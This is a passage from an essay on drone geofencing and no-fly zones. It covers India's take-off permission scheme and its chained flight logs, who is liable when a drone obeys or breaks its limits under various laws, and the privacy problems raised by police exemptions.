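*NPNT Test SOP* (2021), a procedure for testing such drones, shows what that log had to contain. The drone had to record each take-off, each landing, and each departure from the permitted area or time, with at least one entry per second during a breach. Each log also contained a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the previous log, so an operator who deleted one would leave a visible gap.

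The scheme therefore made permission a hard constraint only at take-off. For the rest of the flight, it relied on these log checks, which tested whether the drone had recorded a breach. This is useful to an investigator but doesn't keep the drone out of a helicopter's path.

The two defaults also fail in different ways. If a zone disappears from a list of forbidden places, as Disney's did, drones can fly where they shouldn't, whereas a failed permission server grounds drones that should fly. Grounding drones is safer for most flights but can be worse for a search-and-rescue team, which would need permission issued in advance or a way to fly without it.

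India's rules took effect in December 2018, and Ishwar's *No-permission, no-takeoff policy* reports the first compliant flight, by two Indian companies at Tumakuru. New rules in 2021 narrowed the scheme, so that a drone needs no permission below 400 feet in "green" zones, or below 200 feet in the area between 8 and 12 kilometres from an airport's perimeter, according to Business Standard. Nearly 90 per cent of Indian airspace is now green, the government told Parliament in an answer that included registration data up to January 2026.

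The parcel drone cruises at 200 feet, so it would probably need no permission on an ordinary Indian suburban route, and a take-off lock would have nothing to check. It is unclear whether new drones must still have the lock. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, presented the 2021 changes as a reduction in paperwork, including a cut from 25 forms to 5. The changes suggest that the government thought low-risk flying didn't need permission before every flight, but they don't show that the lock failed technically.

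### When an obedient drone causes harm

Suppose the parcel drone stays more than 10 metres from the stranger with the dog, but a rotor blade breaks off and injures him.

The injured man's claim against the operator depends on the country's law. German air law makes the keeper of an aircraft, including a drone, liable for injuries to people on the ground regardless of fault. In countries where he must prove negligence, the drone's compliance with the 10-metre limit will help the company, but a court can still ask whether the company inspected the rotors.

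He might also have a claim against the manufacturer. A new EU directive on product liability applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of fault, unless the defect results from complying with a legal requirement.

Because of this exception, liability can depend on who set the constraint. For example, a drone might stop at a geofence, fail to reach its landing site, and fall on someone when its battery runs out. The manufacturer may have a defence if the law required that exact behaviour, but not if it chose the behaviour itself. If the defence succeeds, the injured person may have to pursue a public authority, which many legal systems make difficult. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to leave limits to regulators, whether or not that produces better limits.

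Ranked rules also don't settle who pays when a drone follows them correctly and still causes damage. Suppose the drone's battery fails and it correctly chooses an empty garden over a crowded playground, but destroys a greenhouse. It would be odd to make the greenhouse's owner pay for that choice. In the American case *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a ship's crew kept it tied to a dock during a storm, and the waves drove it against the dock. The court found that the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay for the damage. On the same principle, a parcel company could owe compensation even when its drone landed in the right place.

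### When a drone breaks its constraints

If the drone enters the helipad zone and makes a helicopter crash, the first task is to find out why:

- If the operator had switched off the geofence or ignored an update, the operator is the obvious defendant.
- If the geofence had the right data but the drone failed to brake, attention turns to the manufacturer, unless the operator had overloaded the drone.
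- If the zone was missing or in the wrong place, the supplier of the data may be responsible.

More than one party may have to pay. For example, an operator that knew its map was out of date can't blame everything on the supplier.

In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), an American appeals court held that the chart publisher Jeppesen could be strictly liable for a defective paper chart, even though it had taken the landing procedure from the government. A company that turns official zones into files for drones does similar work, so the case offers a precedent for liability when its data is wrong. The EU directive could also cover such a company, because it counts some digital services as components of a product and gives live traffic data for a navigation system as an example. A live feed of no-fly zones seems similar, but a court would have to decide whether it qualifies.

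The injured person will usually have trouble proving any of this, because the operator and manufacturer hold the flight logs and the software. Under the EU directive, courts can order them to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A signed, chained log like India's would help more directly, as long as someone other than the operator keeps a copy.

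Criminal punishment is harder to apply to a fleet. The pilot who hit the firefighting plane in Los Angeles went to prison for a reckless decision he made himself. If a parcel drone hit a plane, perhaps no single person would have made a comparable decision. A regulator could instead fine the company or take away its permit.

### Police drones and other exemptions

Most no-fly zones have exceptions for some public bodies. Police, military and air ambulance aircraft may enter the Disney zones under stated conditions. Under Part 74, public bodies could enter standard zones, and for sensitive operations they could notify the site manager orally and follow up in writing within seven days. In a special zone, the agency responsible for the site could fly its own drones without the FAA's approval.

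The security case for exempting some drones from geofences is strong. In the FAA's example, emergency crews use a drone to look at a disaster in a chemical plant before sending people in. If the geofence had no exemption, they would have to go in without seeing the site first. Keeping other drones out also makes hostile ones easier to recognise. In 2026 the American government justified a no-drone zone along the Mexican border, one nautical mile deep and 400 feet high, on security grounds. FedScoop's *DOT sets up no-drone zone along southern border* quotes the agencies' claim that the zone will protect federal staff and reduce risks to their operations.

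The privacy objection is that the exempt bodies often have the most power over the people they film. Someone in a garden can't tell whether a police drone is looking for a missing child or watching the house. Under Part 74, the site manager would hear about the flight, but the people below would not. In a special zone, the agency that asked for the restriction could fly its own cameras there and refuse permission to a news crew. The FAA recognises that First Amendment activity, including news reporting, may require more than a quick transit through a standard zone, and it asked for comments on whether its wording allows this.

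This objection is much stronger against general exemptions than against narrow ones. A police drone may need to cross a boundary quickly without needing to record every garden on the way. Engineers can separate the two permissions, much as a host's policy in Privaros could, so that an emergency lifts the geofence but not the limits on storing images. The emergency permission should also expire and cover only a stated area, so that a stolen police key can't open every zone in the country.

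Florida's drone law already takes a narrower approach, forbidding police to gather evidence or other information with a drone unless an exception applies, such as a search warrant or an imminent danger to life. Software could check a signed warrant, but for imminent danger it would have to accept an officer's declaration. Someone outside the police should then review the declaration and the flight log. The people in the gardens need a right to request this review, since they have no other way to find out why the drone was there.
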